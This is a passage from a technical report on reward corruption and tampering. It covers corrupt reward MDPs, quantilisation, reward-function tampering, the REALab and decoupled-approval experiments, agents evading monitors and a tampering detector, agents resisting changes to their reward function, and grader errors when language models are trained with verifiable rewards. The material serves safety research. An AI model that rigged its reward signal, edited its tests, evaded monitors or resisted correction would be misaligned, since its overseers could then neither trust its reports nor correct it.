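Suppose instead that every average report is within ε of the true average reward. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π and Ṽ(π) for its value according to the reports. The two values differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Let π∗ be the truly optimal policy and π̃ the policy that is optimal according to the reports. Then

V(π∗) ≤ Ṽ(π∗) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ṽ(π̃) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̃) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

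The middle step holds because π̃ is optimal for the reported rewards. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), the same bound as for a reward network's prediction errors. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses a similar lemma for slightly perturbed rewards.

The bound is tight. Suppose a robot chooses once between two rooms and stays there. One room earns 1 per step and the other 1 − 2ε, but the monitor reports 1 − ε for both. The robot may then choose the worse room and lose exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

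If the errors are small enough, the agent loses nothing. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses the fact that the optimal Q-values also change by at most ε/(1 − γ). If the best action's Q-value in each state is at least g higher than any other action's, errors below g(1 − γ)/2 can't change the optimal policy. In the nine-cell grid, where g is about 0.01, this guarantees the optimal policy only for errors below 0.00005. Larger errors may also be harmless, since the worst case requires them to favour the wrong action at every step.

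*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2017), calls the assumption of uniformly small errors seemingly natural but rejects it, pointing out that all the paper's examples of failure violate it. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the highest possible reward. If the true reward there is 0 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then ε is 1, and the bound of 2/(1 − γ) is twice the largest loss any policy could suffer.

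### The corrupt reward MDP

To study such failures, Everitt and colleagues define the corrupt reward MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1. A corruption function C_s for each state s turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes:

r̂^e(s) = C_s( r^e(s) )

If state s is not corrupt, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, C_s turns every reward into 1. Every row of the shower's error-rate matrix would therefore have a 1 in the same column, so the matrix would not be invertible.

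A corrupt reward MDP is a monitored MDP whose monitor has one state and one action, gives a monitor reward of 0 and never returns ⊥. The corruption function is the monitor function, except that it also takes the environment state as input. Without that input, the monitor state would have to record the robot's location. The monitor's transition rule doesn't use the environment's next state, so this works only if moves are deterministic.

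Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent earns over t steps than the best policy for the same world would. The agent knows only that its world belongs to a given class, so they use its highest regret across that class.

### The mirror-image world

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a no-free-lunch theorem for the case where every reward function and every corruption function is possible. In that case, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

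The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world has the same states and transitions, but its true reward is 1 − r^e(s) and its corruption function is C_s⁻(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward is then

C_s⁻( 1 − r^e(s) ) = C_s( r^e(s) )

which is the same as in the original world. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

If the agent's expected total true reward over t steps is G in the original world, it is t − G in the mirror world, because the two rewards add up to 1 at each step. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can achieve in the original world. The largest total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. The theorem follows if we choose the original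 world with the largest possible M − m, because M − m is the regret of the worst policy in a world.

For example, suppose the house robot can either bake cakes or stand in the shower for 100 steps.

| | Sensor fails in the shower | Mirror world |
|---|---|---|
| Report for baking | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| True reward for baking | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Report for the shower | 1 | 1 |
| True reward for the shower | 0 | 1 |
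| Best possible total | 80 | 100 |

A robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in the first world and 80 in the second, and one that always showers has the reverse. A robot that spends x steps in the shower has a regret of 0.8x in the first world and 80 − 0.8x in the second. Spending half the time in each place gives a regret of 40 in both worlds, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

The mirror world may seem far-fetched, since its sensor overrates baking but is accurate in the shower. A designer who knows that water damages sensors would rule it out. The theorem shows that the agent needs some such knowledge, because it can't tell from the reports alone which world it is in.

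### Bayesian agents under easier conditions

A natural remedy is a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. Such an agent could treat reports as evidence about the true reward and maximize its expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues show that this can fail badly even under the following assumptions:

1. The designers know a set of safe states in which every report is true. All other states are risky.
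2. At most q of the risky states are corrupt.
3. The agent can reach every state from every other and can stay in any state.
4. High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

For any q of at least 2, there is a class of worlds that satisfies all four assumptions but in which the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, it approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1.

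In one construction, the agent can move directly to any of n risky rooms, whose true rewards range from 1/n to 1. The safe states are no better, since they all have the lowest reward. After visiting every room, the agent settles in the one with the highest expected true reward. In another world with the same reports, that room has a true reward of 1/n, while the room with the lowest report has a true reward of 1. Only two rooms are corrupt in this world, so it belongs to the class. The agent has the same evidence in both worlds, so it makes the same choice. An agent that simply maximizes reported reward has the same worst-case regret.

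This result concerns the worst case. If the agent's initial probabilities are accurate, no other agent does better on average, and a world where its favourite room is corrupt may be very unlikely. Everitt and colleagues reply that such worlds are not rare accidents. In their examples, the agent prefers the corrupt states because it seeks high reports and the reports from those states are inflated. A designer who assumes that faults occur at random will underestimate this danger.

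### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If it receives a false reward of 1 in the shower, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. In each state s, it receives a report, possibly blank, about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

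Suppose there are two rooms with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one room produces false reports. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, since either report might be false. If the agent instead receives reports about both rooms from each room, and all of them agree on 0 and 1, these must be the true rewards, because any other pair would require both rooms to produce false reports.

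The general theorem assumes that reports received in safe states are true or blank and that at most q other states produce false reports. The agent can reach every state. It can then learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if, for every state s′, at least one of two conditions holds:

- it can receive reports about s′ in some safe state, or
- it can receive reports about s′ in more than 2q states.

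Under the second condition, at most q of the reports are false, so more than half are true and a majority vote gives the right answer. For q = 2, five states are enough. For the Bayesian agent that maximizes true reward, regret per step then tends to zero.

The proof uses a random walk and gives a very loose bound on the learning time. For a grid of 25 cells with five actions, where the longest trip takes eight moves, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps.

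Monitored MDPs allow a similar check because the environment reward is the same in every monitor state. If the owner, a camera and a visitor can each assess the same chore, and at most one reports falsely, the robot can take a majority vote. The reward table would need a separate entry for each source, because a single running average would mix the false reports with the true ones.

Both checks assume that errors depend on where the report comes from, not on what it is about. If everyone in the house wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, the robot hears the same false report everywhere. Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the result to errors in the agent's senses, and suggest that mistaken human judgements need different assumptions.

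They also compare three ways of learning from people. A careful human evaluation can take place in a laboratory where the designers trust the equipment, which satisfies the first condition. Stories can describe almost any state and may reach the agent in many places, which could satisfy the second. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers rewards from a person's actions, which mostly give information about nearby states, so a sensor that misreads those actions in one place can still mislead the agent.

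### Choosing at random among good options

When the agent can't check its reports, it can choose at random among good options instead of relying entirely on the highest report. This is called quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor (2016). In the simplest version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reported reward of at least δ, and stays there.

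Suppose there are |S| states, none of them known to be safe, and the four assumptions above hold. About (1 − δ)|S| or more states then qualify. If q of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, the agent picks a good one with probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|). Its expected reward per step is therefore at least

δ [ 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|) ]

This is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a regret per step of at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². With 100 rooms, two of them corrupt, this bound is about 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the Bayesian agent. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06.

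The guarantee holds on average over the agent's random choice of room. With 100 rooms, the agent has up to a 14 per cent chance of picking a corrupt room, where it then stays forever. It also gives up some reward when no room is corrupt, since it doesn't always choose the best one.

How an agent randomises also matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to the same corrupt state. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest reported reward, which leads to the corrupt state, and its random actions nearly always lead there too. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the good one half the time.

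If the agent can't stay in one state, it has to choose among policies that collect rewards in different states. The general version of the algorithm first estimates the value of every stationary policy, which is impractical because even a grid of 25 cells with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies. The guarantee is also weaker, because an agent that has to travel spends less time in states with high rewards.

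Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which reports a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and its empty tiles have a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

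| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's average reported reward was about 0.92 in all three grids, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better with two or four goals, but their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45.

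The results with one goal don't match the theory. No tile has a reported reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, meet all three thresholds. Each agent should choose the goal half the time and average about 0.45. The figures of 0.133 and 0.049 are too low to be due to chance over 100 runs, so the tested agents must have differed from the definition. The results with two and four goals are close to the expected 0.60 and 0.72.

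Later work also limits how hard an agent optimizes a doubtful reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy reward unless the proxy contains a vast amount of information about what the designers want, and that limiting the agent's capability can prevent this. Another approach keeps the agent close to a reference policy whose behaviour the designers already accept. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) assume only that reported and true rewards correlate in the states that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the reports may be arbitrarily wrong, as in the shower example. Under this assumption, penalizing departures from the reference policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds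 on their work, finds this guarantee weak against the worst reports that fit the assumption, and describes a method that trains the agent against those reports instead.

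## Where tampering and misspecification enter

The results on false reports take the errors as given, but an agent may cause the errors itself or seek out the states where they occur. Even when a report matches the environment reward exactly, that reward may fail to capture what the designers want.

### Misspecification, corruption and tampering

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI system that manages an economy. Its reward combines indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. The table shows how three problems differ in this setting.

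| Problem | What differs | Example | Does a truthful monitor rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | What the designers want and the environment reward | The indicators leave out pollution | No |
| Corruption | The environment reward and the report | The statistics office counts some exports twice | Yes |
| Tampering | The environment reward and the report, because of something the agent did | The system changes the unemployment survey so that fewer people count as unemployed | Yes |

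A truthful monitor rules out corruption, including tampering. It can't rule out misspecification, because a monitored MDP doesn't include what the designers want. It also doesn't rule out bias from selective reporting.

Kumar and colleagues make a similar distinction using two assumptions about feedback. Misspecification violates the assumption that feedback is accurate, meaning that what the designers supply represents their preferences. Tampering violates the assumption that feedback is secure, meaning that it reaches the agent unaltered.

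### The boat that never finished

In a well-known case of misspecification, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

The game reported the score correctly. If the score is the environment reward, the monitor is truthful and always shows the reward. As long as the other conditions hold, the convergence theorem guarantees that Q-learning finds the highest-scoring policy, even if that policy is to circle the lagoon forever.

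*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* instead treats the score in the same case as a corrupted report of the true reward. The true reward is what the designers intended, such as the boat's final position in the race. The two match on most routes, but in the lagoon the score is high and the true reward is 0. Under this description the monitor is untruthful, so the theorem doesn't apply.

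Both descriptions are consistent, and the boat behaves the same way in both, but they differ in what makes the monitor truthful. If the environment reward is whatever the designers want, they can verify that the monitor is truthful only by verifying that the score captures their wishes, which is the problem they started with. If the environment reward is the score, truthfulness is easier to check, but the theory doesn't cover misspecification.

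Not every loop of this kind results from maximizing a misspecified reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of a small boat race in which arrow tiles around a circuit give rewards. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back, averaging a visible reward of 9.4 per episode, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.1. The loop was therefore a poor policy even for the visible reward. The prompts also didn't state the goal, so the model may have misunderstood the task.

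### A camera that the robot can rig

This example is original to this report. A robot has one environment state and two environment actions. Action A, washing dishes, gives a reward of 0.6, and action B, standing idle, gives 0. A camera reports these rewards exactly until the robot rigs it. Rigging the camera is a monitor action with a monitor reward of −0.5. Every later report is 1, whatever the robot does, until the robot undoes the change. Undoing it has a monitor reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

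| Plan | Value according to the reports | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Wash dishes forever | 6 | 6 |
| Rig the camera while washing dishes, then keep washing | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Rig the camera while washing dishes, then stand idle | 9.1 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximizes reports therefore values tampering at 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 and honest work at 6. Once it has rigged the camera, A and B produce the same reports, so it has no reason to wash dishes. The agent would prefer tampering as long as the deduction for it, here 0.5, were below 3.6. With the deduction at 0.5, it would prefer honest work if the discount factor were below about 0.56, because the deduction comes immediately and the false reports come later.

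Tampering is never optimal here under the monitored MDP objective, because rigging the camera loses 0.5 and leaves the environment rewards unchanged. Tampering looks optimal only when the report is mistakenly treated as the environment reward, as in ordinary Q-learning.

A reward table removes the apparent gain. Its entries for A and B are the same whether the camera is intact or rigged, so rigging only subtracts 0.5. But the table also absorbs false reports whenever the agent explores with the camera rigged. Suppose 20 per cent of the reports on A and 80 per cent of those on B are false:

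A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

B: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

The agent now stands idle, although it saw no benefit in tampering. This happens because the share of false reports differs between the two actions. If the same share p were false for both, the reported reward would average 0.6 + 0.4p for A and p for B, so A would still have the higher average unless every report was false.

The agent recovers only if the camera is intact. Each further use of B then adds a true 0 to B's average, and after 100 earlier reports on B, 18 more are enough to bring it below A. If the camera is rigged, each further use adds a false 1 instead. The agent also has no incentive to repair the camera, since its table gives the same rewards whether the camera is intact or rigged.

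Separate table entries for the two camera states would keep the rigged camera's reports out of the true averages, but the rigged camera's entries would then be 1, and tampering would again look worth 9.1. It is better to discard every report from the rigged camera, which amounts to replacing it with ⊥. The monitor is then truthful, so the convergence proof applies. The designer has to tell the agent which camera state to distrust, because the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards shows that the agent can't work this out from the reports alone.

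### Exploration finds the tampering

The convergence theorem requires the agent to explore forever, which includes rigging the camera, so the agent is certain to tamper and see the resulting reports. If it uses the reports as its rewards, its estimates converge to 9.1 for rigging the camera now and 8.79 for washing dishes once more and rigging it at the next step, so a greedy agent rigs the camera immediately. The agent is therefore guaranteed to converge to tampering under the same conditions that would lead it to an optimal policy if the reports were truthful.

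If the robot couldn't undo the change, the process would not be ergodic, and a single exploratory attempt would leave it with false reports forever.

An agent that explores better discovers tampering sooner. Under Directed Exploration-Exploitation, for example, rigging the camera would eventually become the least-tried option and therefore the agent's goal. Poor exploration can hide the problem during testing. When Kumar and colleagues placed the objects that carried the feedback too far from the agent's task, the agent did not explore enough to learn that it could tamper with them. The absence of tampering in such a test is weak evidence that a more capable agent, or one trained for longer, would not tamper.

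### When switching the monitor off is harmless

An agent can also affect a monitor by switching it off, which falsifies nothing. The optimal policy in the Button task includes this step because monitoring subtracts 0.2 at every step. Switching the monitor off avoids this penalty, but all environment rewards still apply.

Avoiding the monitor's penalty can still be a strong incentive. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.2 per step adds up to 20. An agent would accept any single loss smaller than that to disable the monitor permanently.

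Switching off the monitor is harmless in the Button task because the agent already knows the rewards it needs, the rewards never change, and the monitor serves only to inform the agent. Each of these conditions can fail in a house. A robot that switches off the camera too early may act on a wrong estimate forever. If the owner later lays a wooden floor that water damages, the robot will not learn that spills have become worse. The owner may also use the camera to check for leaks or to decide whether to keep the robot.

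The agent's objective omits the owner's own use of the camera unless the designer includes it in the rewards. A robot that disables a camera its owner relies on may therefore be following an optimal policy for a misspecified monitor reward. A truthful monitor does not prevent this, because a camera that is off reports only ⊥.

Since Parisi and colleagues allow positive monitor rewards, a designer could reward the agent for leaving the monitor on. In the Button grid, however, a bonus above about 0.01 per step would keep the agent from ever entering the goal, as a constant offset in the reports does. With a monitor reward of 0 in both states, the agent has no reason to prefer the monitor on or off.

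A person watching a robot can often stop it too. The monitored MDP leaves this out, because the environment's transitions don't depend on the monitor. *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (Hudson, 2025) argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to evade a monitor that can trigger interference, since the agent is more likely to achieve the goal if nobody interferes.

Hudson's proposed solution gives the agent a free way to override the monitor and then makes it unattractive to use. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if nobody interferes, 4 if the monitor flags it, and 9 if the agent spends 1 on deceiving the monitor. Ordinarily, an agent without the override would choose deception. Under Hudson's scheme, the reward for each action is its value as if the agent had used the override, plus a small bonus for not using it. With a bonus of 0.1, the options are worth:

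- 9.1 for deceiving the monitor
- 10 for acting openly and overriding the monitor
- 10.1 for acting openly and accepting the monitor

The agent optimizes only this immediate reward, with a discount factor of 0, so it acts openly and accepts the monitor.

Hudson's argument is conceptual, with no experiments. The scheme needs good estimates of what each action would be worth without interference, and Hudson expects training would have to allow some overriding. The scheme also gives the agent no reason to help the monitor understand its observations. A plan chosen as if nobody will intervene may also turn out badly when someone does, such as when a person stops a robot halfway down a staircase.

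### Changing the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) classifies tampering by what the agent changes. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains this program. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

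In input tampering, the agent feeds false information to the reward program without changing the program itself. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving. In the racing boat example, by contrast, the reward program and its inputs both worked as intended, and the agent went where the program gave high rewards.

A monitored MDP represents both kinds of tampering as monitor states with false reports. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that changing the reward function is no different from changing its output at every step if the agent observes the same feedback. The distinction still matters for remedies, because protecting the reward program from changes does nothing about a fake picture taped to the camera lens.

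Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-function tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

w_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want w_d = 1 and w_r = −1, but the initial weights wrongly favour rocks. Stepping on a user's tile sets both weights to the intended values. The grid also has a tile for each weight that switches it between −1 and 1. A standard agent gets the most reward by setting both weights to 1 and collecting everything.

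### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which agents have a reason to tamper. In these diagrams, squares represent decisions, diamonds represent the rewards that the agent optimizes, and circles represent everything else. Solid arrows show what can directly affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision.

An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward it optimizes. A standard agent has such a path because its action can change the reward function, which changes the next reward. A design that removes every path of this kind removes the incentive, however capable the agent is. A path does not prove that an incentive exists, because the effect along it may be zero. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives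 the maximum everywhere gains nothing by changing it.

The table compares a standard agent with four alternative designs in the grid of rocks and diamonds.

| Design | What the agent maximizes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rewards it will receive | Sets both weights to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, anticipating changes | Future states, scored by today's function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
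| Current function, ignoring changes | The same, planned as if today's function would always guide it | Passes the user and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended reward, inferred from the user's feedback | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent score future states with its current reward function. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the outcome with that function, so changing the function later cannot raise the score. The robot with a reward table does something similar when it values both camera states with the same table.

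Changing the agent's reward function would change its later actions and therefore future states. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to protect its current function, even a wrong one, and so avoids users who might change it. An agent that ignores this plans as if it would always pursue its current function, so it has no such reason to protect it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of SARSA may anticipate them. The choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting people correct it.

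An agent that ignores changes neither resists nor seeks correction. In the grid, it collects diamonds because its direct route crosses the user's tile. If the user stood elsewhere, it would keep collecting rocks.

A direct-learning agent seeks correction because the user's feedback is evidence about the intended reward. But designers must specify in advance how feedback relates to the intended reward, including feedback that the agent has influenced. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, since it never observes the intended reward. The agent may also seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user by force.

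The counterfactual design avoids specifying that relationship. The agent instead predicts what the user would have taught it under the safe policy, which requires a good causal model and can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Input tampering needs a different remedy. In a second version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's picture of the goal area, and the agent can stick images of diamonds on its camera lens. In principle, a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input solves this, because it can be written to give a reward only when the agent has made exactly the right moves. But writing it that way requires knowing the right moves, and a designer who knew them could program them directly.

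In 2012, Bill Hibbard suggested the more practical approach of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest camera image. An agent that predicts its future observations has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, because the fake images may later come off the lens. Covering the lens then changes the camera image but not the belief used to compute the reward.

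This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult when a neural network stores them as long lists of numbers. The observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task. Further training can change how the network represents its beliefs, so an agent that anticipates such changes may have a reason to resist them.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs could read the function, an agent might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also state that their designs do not solve misspecification. For example, a boat that scored future states with its current reward function would still circle the lagoon.

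### Tampering in a physical simulator

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a three-dimensional simulator, to test whether agents tamper in practice. REALab stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same world as the agent, so the agent can change the number it reads by pushing or carrying the blocks. Moving one block distorts the next piece of feedback, while moving the other distorts all later feedback. Most simulators prevent this by passing the reward to the agent through a channel its actions can't affect.

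In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The large apple is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. A standard agent trained on the rewards stored in the blocks went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) uses REALab to test an alternative. At each step, a supervisor gives an action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest score, so its discount factor can be 0.

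An agent that queries approval for its current action can still gain by tampering. Suppose approval is 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for moving a block, but moving a block adds 10 to the reported approval at that step. The agent then receives 1 for collecting the apple and 10 for moving the block.

Decoupled approval applies the idea, from decoupled reinforcement learning, that the agent should receive feedback on something other than what it is doing. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, a, and asks for feedback on the other, k. If it moves the block half the time, the distortion adds an average of 5 to the feedback on each action. The feedback then averages 6 for the apple and 5 for the block, so the difference is still 1.

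The proof assumes that the distortion is a number c(s′) that depends on the next state s′ but not on the question. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval. A policy-gradient agent adjusts its parameters θ in proportion to the reported approval times ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. The average adjustment is proportional to

E[ (δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s) ] + E[c(s′)] E[∇log π(k | s)]

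The last term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The product's second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average adjustment.

Uesato and colleagues also give a Q-learning version and prove that the differences between its estimates converge to the differences in true approval. The proof uses the same 1993 theorem by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh as the proof for the reward table. This version has to take larger update steps for actions it rarely queries, or it can converge to a policy that tampers.

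The rigged camera violates the assumption because it replaces reports with 1 instead of adding to them. If the questions were independent of whether the camera worked, A and B would have the same share p of false reports, and A would still lead B by 0.6(1 − p), which is zero only if every report is false.

### Results and objections

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and the observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The table gives their results for the apple task.

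| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rewards through blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

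The agent trained directly on true rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate probably reflects accidental contact. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered no more often than that. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, which cut tampering from 78 per cent to 26 or 18 per cent, and decoupling reduced tampering further. Without decoupling, the approval agents optimized only the next report, so they didn't go looking for blocks, but they tampered when collecting apples brought them close to one.

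The penalty failed even though the detector behind it was accurate at first. The detector caught every episode in which a standard agent, not included in its training data, tampered. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

Success in REALab is weak evidence about other settings. An agent can complete the tasks without noticing the blocks, whereas a household robot can hardly avoid the people who judge it. The blocks also carry only one number, and moving them can't permanently raise the feedback for a particular action. This limitation favours decoupled approval because REALab's distortions are close to those the method's proof allows, although Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's assumption does not hold exactly there. Kumar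 and colleagues call the simulator a "valid but incomplete unit test", because failure there is a warning but an agent that passes may still tamper elsewhere.

Decoupled approval also depends on a very good supervisor. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network taken from the agent trained on true rewards, so it could already solve the task. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions, including many that the agent never takes. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could assess.

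The guarantee also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback for questions about those same actions. A personal assistant might show its user an article arguing that assistants should choose what people read. If the article persuades the user, they will give higher approval when later asked about showing such articles. Drawing the question independently of the action does not remove this bias, because the distortion depends on which action the question is about.

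## Do the assumptions hold for language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it first to imitate existing text, then with reinforcement learning. In a common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to a problem and a grader scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The grader is a monitor that rarely fails to return a reward, but the reward it returns is often wrong.

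### Graders as monitors

For a maths problem, the grader is usually a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs unit tests, which check the code's behaviour on a few chosen inputs. Where neither is possible, another language model may grade the response. The grade is the proxy reward, and the environment reward is whether the response is what the developers want.

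These graders can assess every response, so ⊥ is rare, but human raters can assess only a small sample, so most of their reports would be ⊥. Developers therefore train a reward model on the ratings and use its predictions for the unrated responses, much as the plant-watering robot did in the unmonitored half of its room. The reward model can learn the raters' systematic mistakes and add its own.

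An ordinary grader has only one monitor state. But if the model can run commands on the computer that stores the tests, it can also edit the tests. The monitor then has extra states in which its reports are false, like the rigged camera.

As with the racing boat, the definition of the environment reward matters. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that a right answer reached by flawed reasoning counts as a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

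### Far too many states

Each new problem starts a new episode, so a dead end in one response does no lasting harm as long as the developers also restore the grader. But there are too many states. A state includes all the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, which is far too many for a training run to visit each one even once or for a table to store their values.

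RLVR also generally uses policy-gradient methods instead of Q-learning. The most common is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response with the others for the same problem. If the grades are r₁, …, r_G, response i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the grades) / (standard deviation of the grades)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every response gets the same grade, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

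A model that samples its tokens at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle it explores forever. Real training runs are too short for this to matter. A run of 500 steps with 256 responses each produces 128,000 responses, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing even once. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in its mathematical model of GRPO, a behaviour that starts with zero probability never appears, however good its grade would be.

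### How often graders are wrong

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes these measurements:

| Grader | Measured errors |
|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checkers, maths | Reject 7 to 14 per cent of right answers on average; at least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are right |
| Unit tests for real software repairs | On 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed |
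| A language model as judge, maths | Accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones |
| A learned reward model, maths | Accepted 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones |

Graders of the same type can differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Unit tests often accept wrong code because they cover too few cases, but when language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9 per cent of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

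A grader's error rate also depends on the responses it grades. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one, even though the monitor function was the same. An error rate measured before training may therefore be badly out of date by the end.

### Random errors

If a grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, a single number determines the direction of learning in Rad and colleagues' model:

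J = P(pass | right answer) − P(pass | wrong answer)

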